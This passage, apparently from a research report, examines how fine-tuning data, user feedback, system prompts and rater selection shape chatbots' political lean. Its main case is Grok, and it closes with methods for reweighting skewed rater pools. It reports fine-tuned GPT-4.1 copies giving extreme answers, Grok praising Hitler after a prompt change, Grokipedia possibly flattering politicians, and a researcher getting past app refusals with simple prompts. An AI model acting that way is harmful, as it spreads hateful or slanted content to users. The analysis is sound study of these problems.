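|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 |
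| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 |
| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | −0.135 |
| Left-leaning business advice | 62 | +0.131 |
| Workplace advice focused on diversity | 50 | +0.152 |
| Right-leaning think tanks | 147 | −0.07 |
| Left-leaning think tanks | 92 | +0.11 |

The think-tank answers are the closest to a real community's writing, because people wrote them and the researchers used them almost unchanged. The right-leaning set, from the Tax Foundation, the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute, dealt with taxes and economic policy, yet the model's average score on the environment fell from 0.63 to 0.49 after training on it. The left-leaning set covered gun policy and immigration as well as the minimum wage, so its effect on the model's criminal justice score is weaker evidence that a slant spreads to new subjects.

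Some answers were extreme. The copy trained on right-leaning economics wrote that racial disparities come mainly from differences in skills and preferences, and the left-leaning copy wrote that redistributing power usually takes violence or the threat of it. But the slant of the training data doesn't fully explain this. On prompts designed to draw out extreme right-wing views, the extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 after training on either right-leaning economics or the balanced answers. The right-leaning copy also became more extreme on left-wing prompts. Fine-tuning seems to have weakened GPT-4.1's general restraint as well as changing its politics.

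Graham and colleagues also put five training examples in the original model's prompt, without fine-tuning it. This moved its answers in the same direction, but on topics other than economics the shift was usually smaller than with fine-tuning. The model apparently already associated these economic views with a wider political outlook, and fine-tuning strengthened that association. When asked about physical directions, the copies trained on right-leaning economics chose "right", "clockwise" or "starboard" slightly more often than the original did, although this may just be an association between words.

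### How much data it takes, and when a slant spreads

Fifty examples were enough to shift GPT-4.1, but every example leaned the same way, and the model trained on the set four times with nothing else mixed in. The result therefore doesn't show that fifty partisan users could shift a commercial chatbot. When Graham and colleagues mixed the economics answers with an equal number of ordinary questions and answers, the left-leaning copy kept about half of its shift, and the right-leaning copy still showed a clear shift in only two of the ten categories. A company's training data would normally dilute a slant far more than this equal mix did.

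The effect also depends on the model. The same economics answers moved Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model from Google, by only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

The effect also depends on the subject of the training data. GPT-4.1 became more right-leaning on unrelated topics after training on 100 answers about music that favored country over pop and hip-hop. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports no clear political shift in two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, one trained on preferences for coastal sports teams and the other on preferences for southern teams. The two copies answered most of nine political questions similarly, though both occasionally gave radical answers. Perhaps models link country music to conservatism more strongly than they link southern teams to it, but the studies also used different models and questions, so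 comparing them can't establish this.

### Imitation and approval

Training a model on a community's posts teaches it to write like the members, while training on the same members' ratings teaches it to produce what they like. The results can be quite different, because someone who posts insults all day may still prefer a polite answer from a chatbot.

A model trained to imitate a community's writing should reproduce its tone and its internal disagreements. In CommunityLM, the model fine-tuned on Republican writing gave "liar" a probability of 3.0% and "hero" 2.1% after the words "Dr. Fauci is a". Raters from the same community might prefer "liar" to "hero" in that ratio, about 1.4 to 1. If a chatbot originally used the two words equally often, training it on those preferences under the RLHF formula with β at 0.25 would make it use "liar" about 3.7 times as often as "hero". Training on approval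 can therefore exaggerate a majority that imitation would reproduce at roughly its actual size.

But approval can only favor answers that the model already produces or that the developer supplies. Meta's chatbot became bubblier when trained on users' heart reactions but was still recognizably an assistant, while GPT-4chan wrote like an anonymous poster on /pol/. *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse* (2025) trained LLaMA-2 on comments from 16 online communities and scored the model partly on how closely its replies matched real ones. That score measures how well the model imitates commenters, not its political lean.

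The two methods also give weight to different people. Imitation favors those who post the most and ignores those who only read, while approval counts readers if they vote. With imitation, the result also depends on which side of a conversation the model copies. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained models on WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with GPT-3.5. One Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, probably because the answers it learned to copy came from GPT-3.5, which tended to stay neutral, rather than from the users.

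A model trained on a community's most popular posts learns to imitate what that community approves of. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of training with posts from X in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*. They trained four models on short posts with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, and compared them with copies trained on long posts that had none. With Llama 3 8B, the popular posts lowered accuracy on a set of science questions from 72.1% to 57.2%. When the team selected posts by popularity alone, regardless of length, accuracy was 54.1% with popular posts and 70.7% with unpopular ones. They did not measure political lean, but the results show that training on a platform's most popular posts can affect a model differently from training on its other posts.

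A reward model's political lean may not come from raters' approval. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* found that reward models also leaned left after training on datasets of everyday and scientific facts. The experiment by Ali and colleagues is better evidence about the effect of approval because it changed only the raters.

### Whether later training removes a slant

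None of these experiments put a partisan model through a company's full safety training and then measured its politics again. The available evidence is indirect and mixed.

Some evidence suggests that a slant could persist through later training. Feng and colleagues' model copies still differed after they were all trained on the same hate-speech data. Bhatia and colleagues found that fine-tuning on example answers largely set a model's values, often early in training, and that standard preference training afterward usually changed them little. In ordinary preference data, the chosen and rejected answers tend to express similar values, so the model gets little information about which values to favor.

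However, one method of preference training raised the share of supportive answers about climate change by 27 percentage points. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers that differed in values, preference training could change the model's positions, as it did in PoliTune. Safety training might therefore remove a political slant if it includes politically contrasting answers, but leave much of the slant in place if it only teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests.

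Other damage from platform text has also been hard to undo. Xing and colleagues gave the Llama model trained on popular X posts ten times as much general instruction training as before. It was still about 17 percentage points worse than the original model on both the science questions and a test of resistance to harmful requests.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that adding 4chan text to a model's original training data made its raw output more toxic. But when the researchers steered the models away from toxicity, those trained on up to 10% 4chan text were less toxic than those trained only on clean data. Exposure to toxic text may make toxicity easier to recognize and suppress. Toxicity is probably easier to define than partisanship, though. The 4chan text in this study was also only a small part of the original training data, whereas Kilcher used it to fine-tune a finished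 model.

### How far to trust political tests

Many of these results depend on questionnaires written for people, and a model's answers to them can be unstable. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* cites a 2024 study in which answers flipped when models had to choose from a fixed set of options, and changed again after slight rewording. Scores for models without fine-tuning may mean very little. According to The Decoder, Rozado noted that these models often gave incoherent answers to political questions.

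The Political Compass Test's scoring also makes small shifts hard to interpret. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) worked out how the test weights its answers. Switching one answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by an average of 1.11 points and the social score by 0.47. The average economic shifts in Feng and colleagues' experiment, 0.61 and 0.90 points, are smaller than the effect of reversing one typical answer. The 6-point social shift from training on left-leaning Reddit is equivalent to reversing about 13 answers, so it is much harder to dismiss as noise.

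Better scoring can help. *Navigating the digital spectrum* uses the probabilities a model gives to all four options, so a nearly even split doesn't look like a firm opinion. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) checks whether a model agrees more with one side's statements than with the other's, so a model that agrees with everything should score as neutral.

Open-ended answers are a stronger check than ratings on a scale, because people usually ask chatbots for explanations. Bhatia and colleagues used 550 open-ended questions, and two of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o's classification of the answers in 92% of a sample. Graham and colleagues had models from three other providers or generations rescore their main results, and the pattern hardly changed. AI judges may be politically biased, but a constant bias would cancel out when the same judge scores both the original model and its fine-tuned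 copy.

The shift went in the same direction on questions where the model chose between two options, which needed no judge. But its size depended heavily on the test. On poll questions, where positive scores lean left, right-leaning training moved GPT-4.1's partisan score from 0.05 to 0.01, and left-leaning training moved it to 0.07. A developer who checked a fine-tuned model only with poll questions could easily miss a change that was obvious in its longer answers.

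## Grok and the users of X

Grok is more closely tied to one platform's users than any other leading chatbot. xAI (now SpaceXAI), which builds Grok, also runs X, where people tag Grok in public conversations to ask whether a post is true. Elon Musk, the company's owner, has promoted Grok as an alternative to chatbots he considers left-leaning. If Grok leans right, X's users and Musk's company are both plausible causes.

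### Who uses X and who posts there

X's American audience has moved toward Republicans. *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reports that 24% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats used X that year, counting people who lean toward each party. Two years earlier, the figures were 20% and 26%. If the parties were the same size, the Republican share of X's partisan users would have risen from about 43% to 56%.

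The gap between the parties is similar for daily use, with 12% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats visiting X every day. But 15% of men use X daily, compared with 6% of women, and adults under 30 are more than four times as likely as those over 65 to be daily users. Feedback from X's regular users would therefore overrepresent men and young people much more than it would Republicans.

Politics makes a bigger difference to who posts. In *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, Törnberg (2026) estimated the partisan balance of political posts using a national election survey that asked people how they voted for president and how often they posted about politics. In 2020, Democratic voters' share of these posts was about 56 percentage points larger than Republican voters' share. By 2024, Republican voters' share was larger by roughly 17 points, a swing of about 73. X's users as a whole still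 leaned slightly Democratic that year.

The swing happened mainly because Democrats posted much less. The total number of posts fell by nearly half, while Republicans' posting stayed comparatively stable. Republicans may also feel more welcome on the site. Pew Research Center found that, among people who post about politics on X, 54% of Republicans said a major reason they do so is that they feel their views are welcome there, compared with 33% of Democrats.

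Törnberg's estimate is rough because it gives everyone who posts several times a day the same weight, even accounts that post hundreds of times. It also covers only American citizens, though much of X's content comes from other countries. But it shows that X's audience and the people who write its political posts can lean in different directions, so it matters which group Grok learns from.

### X posts as training text

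In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), Alex Mahadevan, an AI expert at the Poynter Institute, said that Grok's training data included X posts. Their share of the data is unclear. Researchers have shifted models' politics by training them on one side's posts, but Grok's makers would have mixed X posts with a great deal of other text.

The political effect of training a model on posts from X depends on the dates of the posts, which xAI has not published. Using more posts would not necessarily move a model to the right, because the archive includes years when Democrats did most of the political posting. On Törnberg's figures, if a company trained on all of the political posts from 2020 and 2024, with twice as many from 2020, Democrats would lead by about 32 points in the combined set. If the company used only the 2024 posts, Republicans would lead by 17 points.

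The timing also suggests that recent posts were not the main influence on Grok's early politics. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that, in a study of models available by late summer 2025, Americans judged Grok's answers to controversial political questions to be the most left-wing of any model's. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the researchers put 30 questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 people rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left.

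People still saw Grok as left-wing after the political posts on X had turned Republican. Older posts may have pulled it left, or posts from X may have had little effect compared with the text that all the companies train on. Neither explanation fits well with the idea that X's current posters had made Grok conservative.

### The request for "divisive facts"

On June 21, 2025, Musk asked X's users for examples, rather than ratings, that xAI would use to train Grok. He asked for "divisive facts", which he described as "things that are politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true".

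Many people replied with falsehoods. Czopek's examples include claims that exposure to second-hand smoke isn't real, that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. PolitiFact, the fact-checking site that published the examples, picked these replies because they were false, so they don't show what share of all replies was false.

Removing every false reply would not have made the rest representative, because the people who answered had seen Musk's post and wanted to help make Grok less politically correct. Musk is also responsible for a further skew that came from the wording of his request. Someone who knows a true statistic that embarrasses progressives is more likely to think of it as "politically incorrect" and send it in than someone who knows one that embarrasses conservatives, so even a random sample of Americans would probably have supplied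 a one-sided set of facts.

A small set of such examples could affect a model if xAI fine-tuned it on little else, since 200 slanted economics answers were enough to shift GPT-4.1's politics. But xAI has published no record of which replies, if any, it used. The replies are good evidence of what happens when an owner asks his own followers for training data, but not of what Grok learned.

### Ratings and complaints

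It is also unclear how much xAI trains Grok on users' reactions to its answers. No published experiment on Grok is comparable to Meta's test of hearts on its chatbot. CN Grok, which SpaceXAI trained on Community Notes data, is the clearest documented case of X users' judgments shaping a Grok model, but it is specialized for writing notes.

Complaints have had a more visible effect. In June 2025, Grok wrote that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", a claim several studies support. After a user objected that this was too progressive, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Within weeks, xAI gave Grok new instructions.

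This is user feedback in a sense, but it works very differently from a reward model. One complaint mattered because Musk saw it and agreed with it. A million users could have held the opposite view without affecting Grok, unless one of them persuaded Musk or xAI counted their opinions some other way. The people whose complaints reach Musk are self-selected, and he then decides which complaints to act on.

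### System prompts and the New York Times test

xAI can also change Grok without involving its users. Over the July 4 weekend in 2025, the company updated Grok's system prompt, instructing the chatbot to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. On July 8, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune that Grok had told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and had cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

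That same day, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames, and xAI temporarily took it offline. Some of the remarks followed a post by a troll account, and one user asked which historical figure would be best at dealing with "this problem". Musk said afterwards that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Trolls had provoked Microsoft's Tay in a similar way, but xAI had just told Grok to be less cautious.

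Two earlier incidents had even less to do with users. In February 2025, Grok was under instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, and said that Musk was not involved and that the company had reversed the change. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt and promised to publish its system prompts from then on.

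Because xAI published the prompts, the New York Times could test how they affected Grok's answers. Its reporters used Grok's developer interface to ask 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, under the prompts xAI had used on different dates. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok replied under the May 16 prompt that it couldn't answer without neutral statistics. Under the July 6 prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

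By July 11, the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Its answers still leaned left on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. A few sentences of instructions could therefore move many of Grok's answers but did not make them consistently conservative.

This is the best evidence about the cause of Grok's lean in 2025. If the reporters used the same underlying model throughout, only the instructions changed, so differences in training text or user feedback can't explain the shifts. The Times also tested a version for businesses that runs without the public chatbot's political instructions. The Decoder reports that this version's answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. ChatGPT leans left on some other tests, so "neutral" may only mean that this version was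 close to its rivals. But if it had the same training as the public chatbot, that training had not made it noticeably more conservative than those rivals.

A company's preferences can also enter a model during training. Czopek reports that programmers working under Musk's direction were trying to remove "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" from Grok's replies. If xAI gave its tutors the same goal, their ratings would train the model toward it, and the effect would remain even if the system prompt changed. Someone who saw only the finished chatbot could easily mistake the company's preferences for those of X's users.

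### Grok's answers in 2026

The company was still advertising Grok as politically different from its competitors in 2026. When it released a test version of Grok 4.20, a spokesperson told Fox News that the model was "the only non-woke AI in existence". Musk praised it for answering "no" when asked whether America is on stolen land. ChatGPT and Claude had answered "yes", and Gemini had called the question complex.

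The full results of the Washington Post's June 2026 test are more complicated. Each chatbot had 30 words to answer a question, and a reporter recorded whether the answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The table shows the results reported in Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

| Chatbot or maker | Left-leaning only | Right-leaning only | Both |
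|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Grok and Gemini both look fairly balanced on average, but for different reasons. Gemini usually gave both sides, while Grok took one side in 73% of its answers, split fairly evenly between left and right. Grok was also the only chatbot that often gave right-leaning arguments alone. An average political score would not show these differences. A test with more questions about economics or fewer about social issues might well have scored Grok as right-leaning.

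### Forced choices in the midterms

The conservative site PJ Media (2025) reported in November that Grok recommended voting for Democrats when shown sample ballots. Less than a year later, Convovo's much larger test of midterm choices had the opposite result. Convovo prompted Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol not to hedge, and both could search the web.

The headline figures, 92% Republican for Grok and 97% Democratic for GPT, exclude refusals. In *AI也有政黨傾向？*, the journalist 林 (2026) examined Convovo's published data, which covers 479 races with three answers per race from each model.

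| Answer | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the Republican | 952 | 29 |
| Chose the Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |
| Refused | 375 | 313 |
| Other | 24 | 13 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

Grok chose Republicans in 66% of all its answers, and GPT chose Democrats in 75% of all its answers. Grok chose the Republican even in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts, and GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican ones.

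OpenAI objected that the prompt required a recommendation and that ChatGPT's users would not see such answers. The consumer apps for both models did refuse the question. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who leads Convovo, later got past those refusals with simple prompts and received mostly similar recommendations. The test therefore measures which way the models lean when someone pushes them to choose, rather than what most people see.

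X's users could have influenced Grok most directly through web search. Bot Mutiny reports that X appeared in the search results for 41% of Grok's answers. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39%, and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, so one platform's users may have had some influence on its answers too.

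But posts from X can't account for all of Grok's Republican choices. If X appeared in the results for 41% of the 1,437 answers, or about 589, and Grok chose the Republican in all of them, it must still have chosen Republicans at least 363 more times without results from X. It chose Democrats only 86 times in total, so when it chose between the two parties without results from X, it picked the Republican at least 81% of the time. Some of the results from X may also have been posts by candidates and their campaigns.

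Convovo ran a second test with search turned off. In a first sample of 30 races, Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three, while GPT still picked the Democrat in 24. Parikh concluded that GPT's lean was "in the weights", meaning learned in training, and that Grok's came from what it searched for and which sources it found. In the full set of 479 races, Grok refused all three times in 441 races and GPT in 43.

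The second test doesn't fully support that conclusion about Grok. It also gave the models the candidates' names and parties, so search was not the only change. And a model that refuses may still have a preference. Grok's search terms could themselves reflect a lean from training, since it tended to look up immigration, taxes, crime and energy, while GPT more often looked up healthcare and abortion. Parikh also suspected that both models were searching to justify leans they already had.

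Hidden instructions are another possible explanation. Each request to Grok came with about 1,240 tokens (short pieces of text) that the researchers hadn't written and couldn't see or remove. These may have been routine directions for using search or something political. Convovo couldn't compare Grok's prompts as The New York Times did, because it didn't know what they contained. GPT's lean is just as hard to trace to its users, because the test can't show which part of GPT's training produced it.

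### How Grokipedia describes politicians

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model, launched in October 2025 as a supposedly less biased alternative to Wikipedia. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites earlier research which found that both encyclopedias mostly framed subjects in a left-leaning way, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently further right. That difference could just be a uniform shift across everything in Grokipedia.

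*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares biographies of American politicians on Grokipedia and Wikipedia. Koch and Posztos used a classifier to estimate how likely each sentence's writer was to support conservatives and how likely to support liberals, then measured a biography's lean as the average difference between the two probabilities. In February 2026, 89% of Republicans' biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with 53% of Democrats' biographies. The average rightward shift was 0.126 for Republicans and close to zero for Democrats.

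Koch and Posztos then compared the shift with how the politicians had voted in Congress. They had voting scores for 1,022 politicians, with negative scores for liberals and positive ones for conservatives. In the November data, the best-fitting line was

shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

A positive shift means that Grokipedia's biography leans further right than Wikipedia's.

| Voting score | Predicted shift |
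|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.069 |
| −0.3 | about 0 |
| 0 | +0.067 |
| +0.3 | +0.135 |
| +0.6 | +0.203 |

Compared with Wikipedia's, Grokipedia's biographies lean further left for the most liberal politicians and further right for conservatives. Their lean rises about twice as steeply with a politician's voting score. Biographies of politicians in the exact center also lean further right, and only those of politicians with scores below about −0.3 lean further left.

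Some of the stretching may come from the classifier, which can't reliably tell an author who supports a politician's positions from one who merely describes them. It could therefore mistake a fuller account of a conservative's record for support. Wikipedia's biographies also scored further right for more conservative politicians. But Grokipedia does sometimes add a favorable description. It introduces Ohio governor Mike DeWine's signing of an abortion ban with "A longstanding pro-life advocate", a phrase that Wikipedia's sentence doesn't have.

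Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters, which would be closer to flattery than to a fixed partisan lean. If Grok had simply absorbed the views of a mostly Republican crowd, it would probably describe liberal politicians in a more conservative voice as well. Writing in the voice of supporters could be a general habit of language models, but the study didn't test whether other companies' models would write the biographies the same way.

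User-suggested edits are also unlikely to have sustained the pattern. Koch and Posztos cite a report that Grokipedia stopped reviewing such edits around April 2026, yet average shifts were almost the same in November as in February. They also did not find favoritism toward candidates Musk had supported. Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000 shifted by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for Republicans in similarly contested races. The difference could easily be due to chance, and with only 27 and 31 politicians in the two groups, the study could have missed a small bias.

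### How much of the lean comes from users

X's users probably had little to do with Grok's shift to the right in mid-2025. Prompt changes could produce the shift on their own, and the version without those prompts resembled other companies' chatbots. xAI wrote the prompts, though users supplied the complaint that caught Musk's attention and some of the provocations that led to Grok's worst posts.

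The cause is less certain for the 2026 models. Grok 4.7 could have learned some of its politics from the replies to Musk's request, from newer posts on X or from users' ratings, and no public evidence rules this out. Live posts from X may also have influenced some of its choices in the midterm test. But xAI decided whether to use each source and how much weight to give it, so even a skew that began with users would partly reflect those decisions.

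SpaceXAI could isolate the effect of live posts by running Grok under the same instructions with and without access to X. To measure the effect of ratings, it would have to compare a copy of Grok trained on feedback from X's users with one trained on feedback from a random sample of Americans.

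## Correcting a skewed pool of raters

A company with a skewed pool of raters can adjust the ratings it already has or recruit different people. Pollsters have decades of experience with both. Their methods carry over to chatbots fairly well, but the company still has to decide whose opinions it should represent.

### The Xbox election poll

Reweighting means counting some raters' answers more and others' less so that the sample matches the target population. It can correct even a very lopsided sample. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015), in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, used a poll that ran on the Xbox gaming platform for the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. Anyone on the platform could answer, and 345,858 people did. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and 65% of the sample was under 30, compared with 19% of the electorate.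 The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, but Barack Obama won with about 52% of the two-party vote.

To correct the sample, the team divided voters into 176,256 cells, one for each combination of sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. They estimated Obama's support in each cell, then averaged the estimates, weighting each cell by its share of voters in the 2008 exit polls. There were only about two respondents per cell on average, and many cells had too few to give a usable figure, so the team used a statistical model that also drew on data from similar cells. On the day before the election, the corrected estimate was within 0.6 percentage points of the result. Even for women aged 65 and over, the estimate of Obama's support was 49.5%, against 48.5% in the exit poll.

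The method assumes that the people who answer resemble the people in their cell who don't. This was plausible for the Xbox poll because the cells included party, ideology and past vote, which predict most people's choice of candidate. Adjusting for age and gender alone did not fix the Facebook vaccine survey. A chatbot developer would first have to work out which traits affect ratings. Party probably predicts how people rate an answer about gun control. Enjoyment of flattery may also affect ratings, but no exit poll measures how common it is.

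The mix of respondents can also change from week to week. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) found that much of the apparent movement in the Xbox poll came from Democrats and Republicans responding at different rates, not from voters changing their minds. A chatbot's approval rating could likewise fall after an update because more of its critics started rating it.

### A worked example

In the earlier example, three-quarters of the raters were from group A and a quarter were from group B. If the target population is split evenly, and 90% of A and 20% of B prefer answer X, then 55% of the population prefers X. Each rater's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool, which is 0.67 for A and 2 for B.

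| | B's raters are typical | B's raters are unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Preference among B's raters | 20% | 60% |
| Unweighted result | 72.5% | 82.5% |
| Reweighted result | 55% | 75% |
| True figure | 55% | 55% |

Reweighting gives the correct result if the raters from B are typical of their group, but if they are unusual, it removes only 7.5 points of a 27.5-point error. Training can then magnify the remaining error. Under the RLHF formula with β at 0.25, a model that started out giving two answers equally often would give this one 99% of the time, instead of the 69% that accurate preference data would produce. The developer sees that 60% of the raters from B prefer this answer, but can't tell from the ratings that the figure for the whole group is 20%.

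Weighting also makes the result noisier, because the result then depends heavily on a few people. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 1,000 ratings in this example, it is 750, a quarter less than the actual sample. If B made up only 5% of the pool, each of its ratings would count ten times and the effective sample size would be 190. If nobody from B took part, weighting could not correct for their absence.

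### Estimating who responds

Inverse propensity weighting divides each rating by the chance that it would appear in the data, so a rating with a 10% chance of appearing counts as ten. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) applied it to recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. Its example is a site where horror fans love horror films and hate romances, romance fans have the opposite tastes, and people mostly rate what they like. Almost every recorded rating is then high, so a program that predicted five stars for everything would look accurate.

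Suppose 100 people would give a film five stars and another 100 would give it one star, but only half of the first group and 5% of the second submit a rating. The site records 50 five-star ratings and 5 one-star ratings, an average of 4.6. Dividing each count by its group's response rate restores 100 of each, and the average becomes 3.

For this to work, every opinion must have some chance of appearing, and the developer needs a reasonable estimate of that chance. The developer can estimate it by asking some people to rate randomly chosen items. Yahoo users had volunteered more than 300,000 song ratings, and 5,400 of those users had also rated ten random songs each. Schnabel and colleagues used 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, to estimate how likely people were to volunteer each star rating. Correcting for this reduced the average error of their predictions on the remaining random ratings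 from 1.15 stars to 0.81.

In a second test, on people shopping for coats, they estimated the chances from traits such as age, gender and location instead. The error fell only from 0.92 to 0.86. The datasets differ too much to attribute all of the difference to the random ratings, but random ratings can show when the volunteers from a group are unusual, which is a clear advantage. In the worked example, 20% of a random sample of group B would prefer the answer, compared with 60% of the volunteers, so people who prefer it were six times as likely to take part as those who don't. But nearly everyone in the random sample has to reply, or the sample will be self-selected too.

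Hearts and other optional reactions are harder to correct, because users who don't react may still have liked the answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* tests several methods on existing ratings, with some of the positive ones hidden to imitate users who don't react. On a set of helpfulness ratings, a reward model that counted silence as dislike explained 12% of the variation in true preferences. Plain inverse propensity weighting explained only 6%. A method that estimated both the chance that a silent user liked the answer and the chance that such a user would react explained 31%, and it also did best on the other two datasets. But real users may stay silent for reasons the simulation left out, and the method doesn't correct for who uses the product, only for which answers draw reactions.

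### Principles from a representative panel

Some researchers have recruited a cross-section of the public from the start. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers turned the most widely supported principles into a "constitution", a written list that an AI model uses to judge answers during training.

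The panel matched the adult population on age, gender, income and region, but the recruitment company's tools couldn't balance it by race. The team also screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilots without this screen had produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the screen may have excluded a large part of the public that the panel was meant to represent.

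Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups based on their votes and scored each statement by multiplying its approval rates in the two groups. A statement with 95% approval in one group and 60% in the other would score 0.57, while one with 80% in both would score 0.64. Like the bridging algorithm of Community Notes, this rule ignores the size of each group. The cutoff was about 0.72, equivalent to roughly 85% approval in both groups. Huang and colleagues chose this cutoff so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

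*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects each of the two groups from the other, but a small minority spread across both could lose every vote.

The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and it did equally well at language and math. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe them positively instead of refusing to answer. The experiment can't show how much the recruitment contributed to these results, because it didn't include a model trained on principles written by self-selected volunteers.

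### Choosing raters by lot

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* tests whether a more representative set of raters produces a model closer to the principles in the public's constitution. Sortition means choosing people by lottery, as organizers of citizens' assemblies do. The researchers started with 1,394 raters from PRISM and set quotas to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. They then drew a panel of 145 by lottery, the largest panel that could meet the quotas. Of all the lotteries that met the quotas, they used the one that gave the people least likely to be chosen the highest possible chance.

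The team used the lottery to train two models. They trained the "Hard Panel" model only on ratings from the 145 people chosen, and the "Soft Panel" model on everyone's ratings, weighting each rater by the chance of being picked. For comparison, they trained one model on all the PRISM ratings without weights and another on ratings from PRISM's own sample of Americans.

GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions based on the constitution's 75 clauses and ranked the models' answers to each question five times. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with four points for first place and none for last.

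| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 1.49 |
| All PRISM ratings | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394, weighted | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |

The Hard Panel model's answer ranked above the answer from the model trained on all the ratings 61.8% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the Soft Panel model. The order was the same in versions with one and three billion parameters. The Soft Panel's lead over the unweighted ratings doubled from 0.038 points in the smallest model to 0.076 in the largest.

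Demographics probably do not explain the Hard Panel's success. The researchers prove that the Soft Panel's training objective equals the Hard Panel's objective averaged over every panel the lottery could draw. If only the demographic mix mattered, the two models should have scored about the same. This panel may have been a lucky draw. All the models also trained for the same number of steps, so the Hard Panel model went through its small dataset about 20 times, while the model trained on all the ratings went through its larger one twice. The models ranked in the same order when the researchers shortened the training, but they did not compare the Hard Panel with 145 raters picked without quotas.

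The Soft Panel's small gain could also have come from stopping prolific raters from counting more than others, which the unweighted version doesn't do. Only 56 of the 145 panelists were based in the United States, and the quotas didn't cover politics, which PRISM doesn't record.

### Offering raters a real choice

Even a representative panel can choose only among the answers it sees. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, the first group's votes can't reveal that preference.

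The team, most of whom worked at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, using nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each request, participants chose among answers that reflected different values, such as tradition or self-expression. The researchers then put the same requests to 21 language models in English. The models' answers covered only 41% of people's preferences. On average, only 15% of a model's sets of four answers included one that leaned toward traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

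Zhang and colleagues also had an AI judge relabel PRISM's conversations as if every rater favored the same value, such as tradition. Fine-tuning on these labels barely changed the models, because the answers being compared were so similar. When the answers were deliberately varied, the fine-tuned models beat the originals on the chosen value about 70% to 90% of the time. A company could therefore replace all its raters and see little change in its model's values if the answers they compare are too similar.

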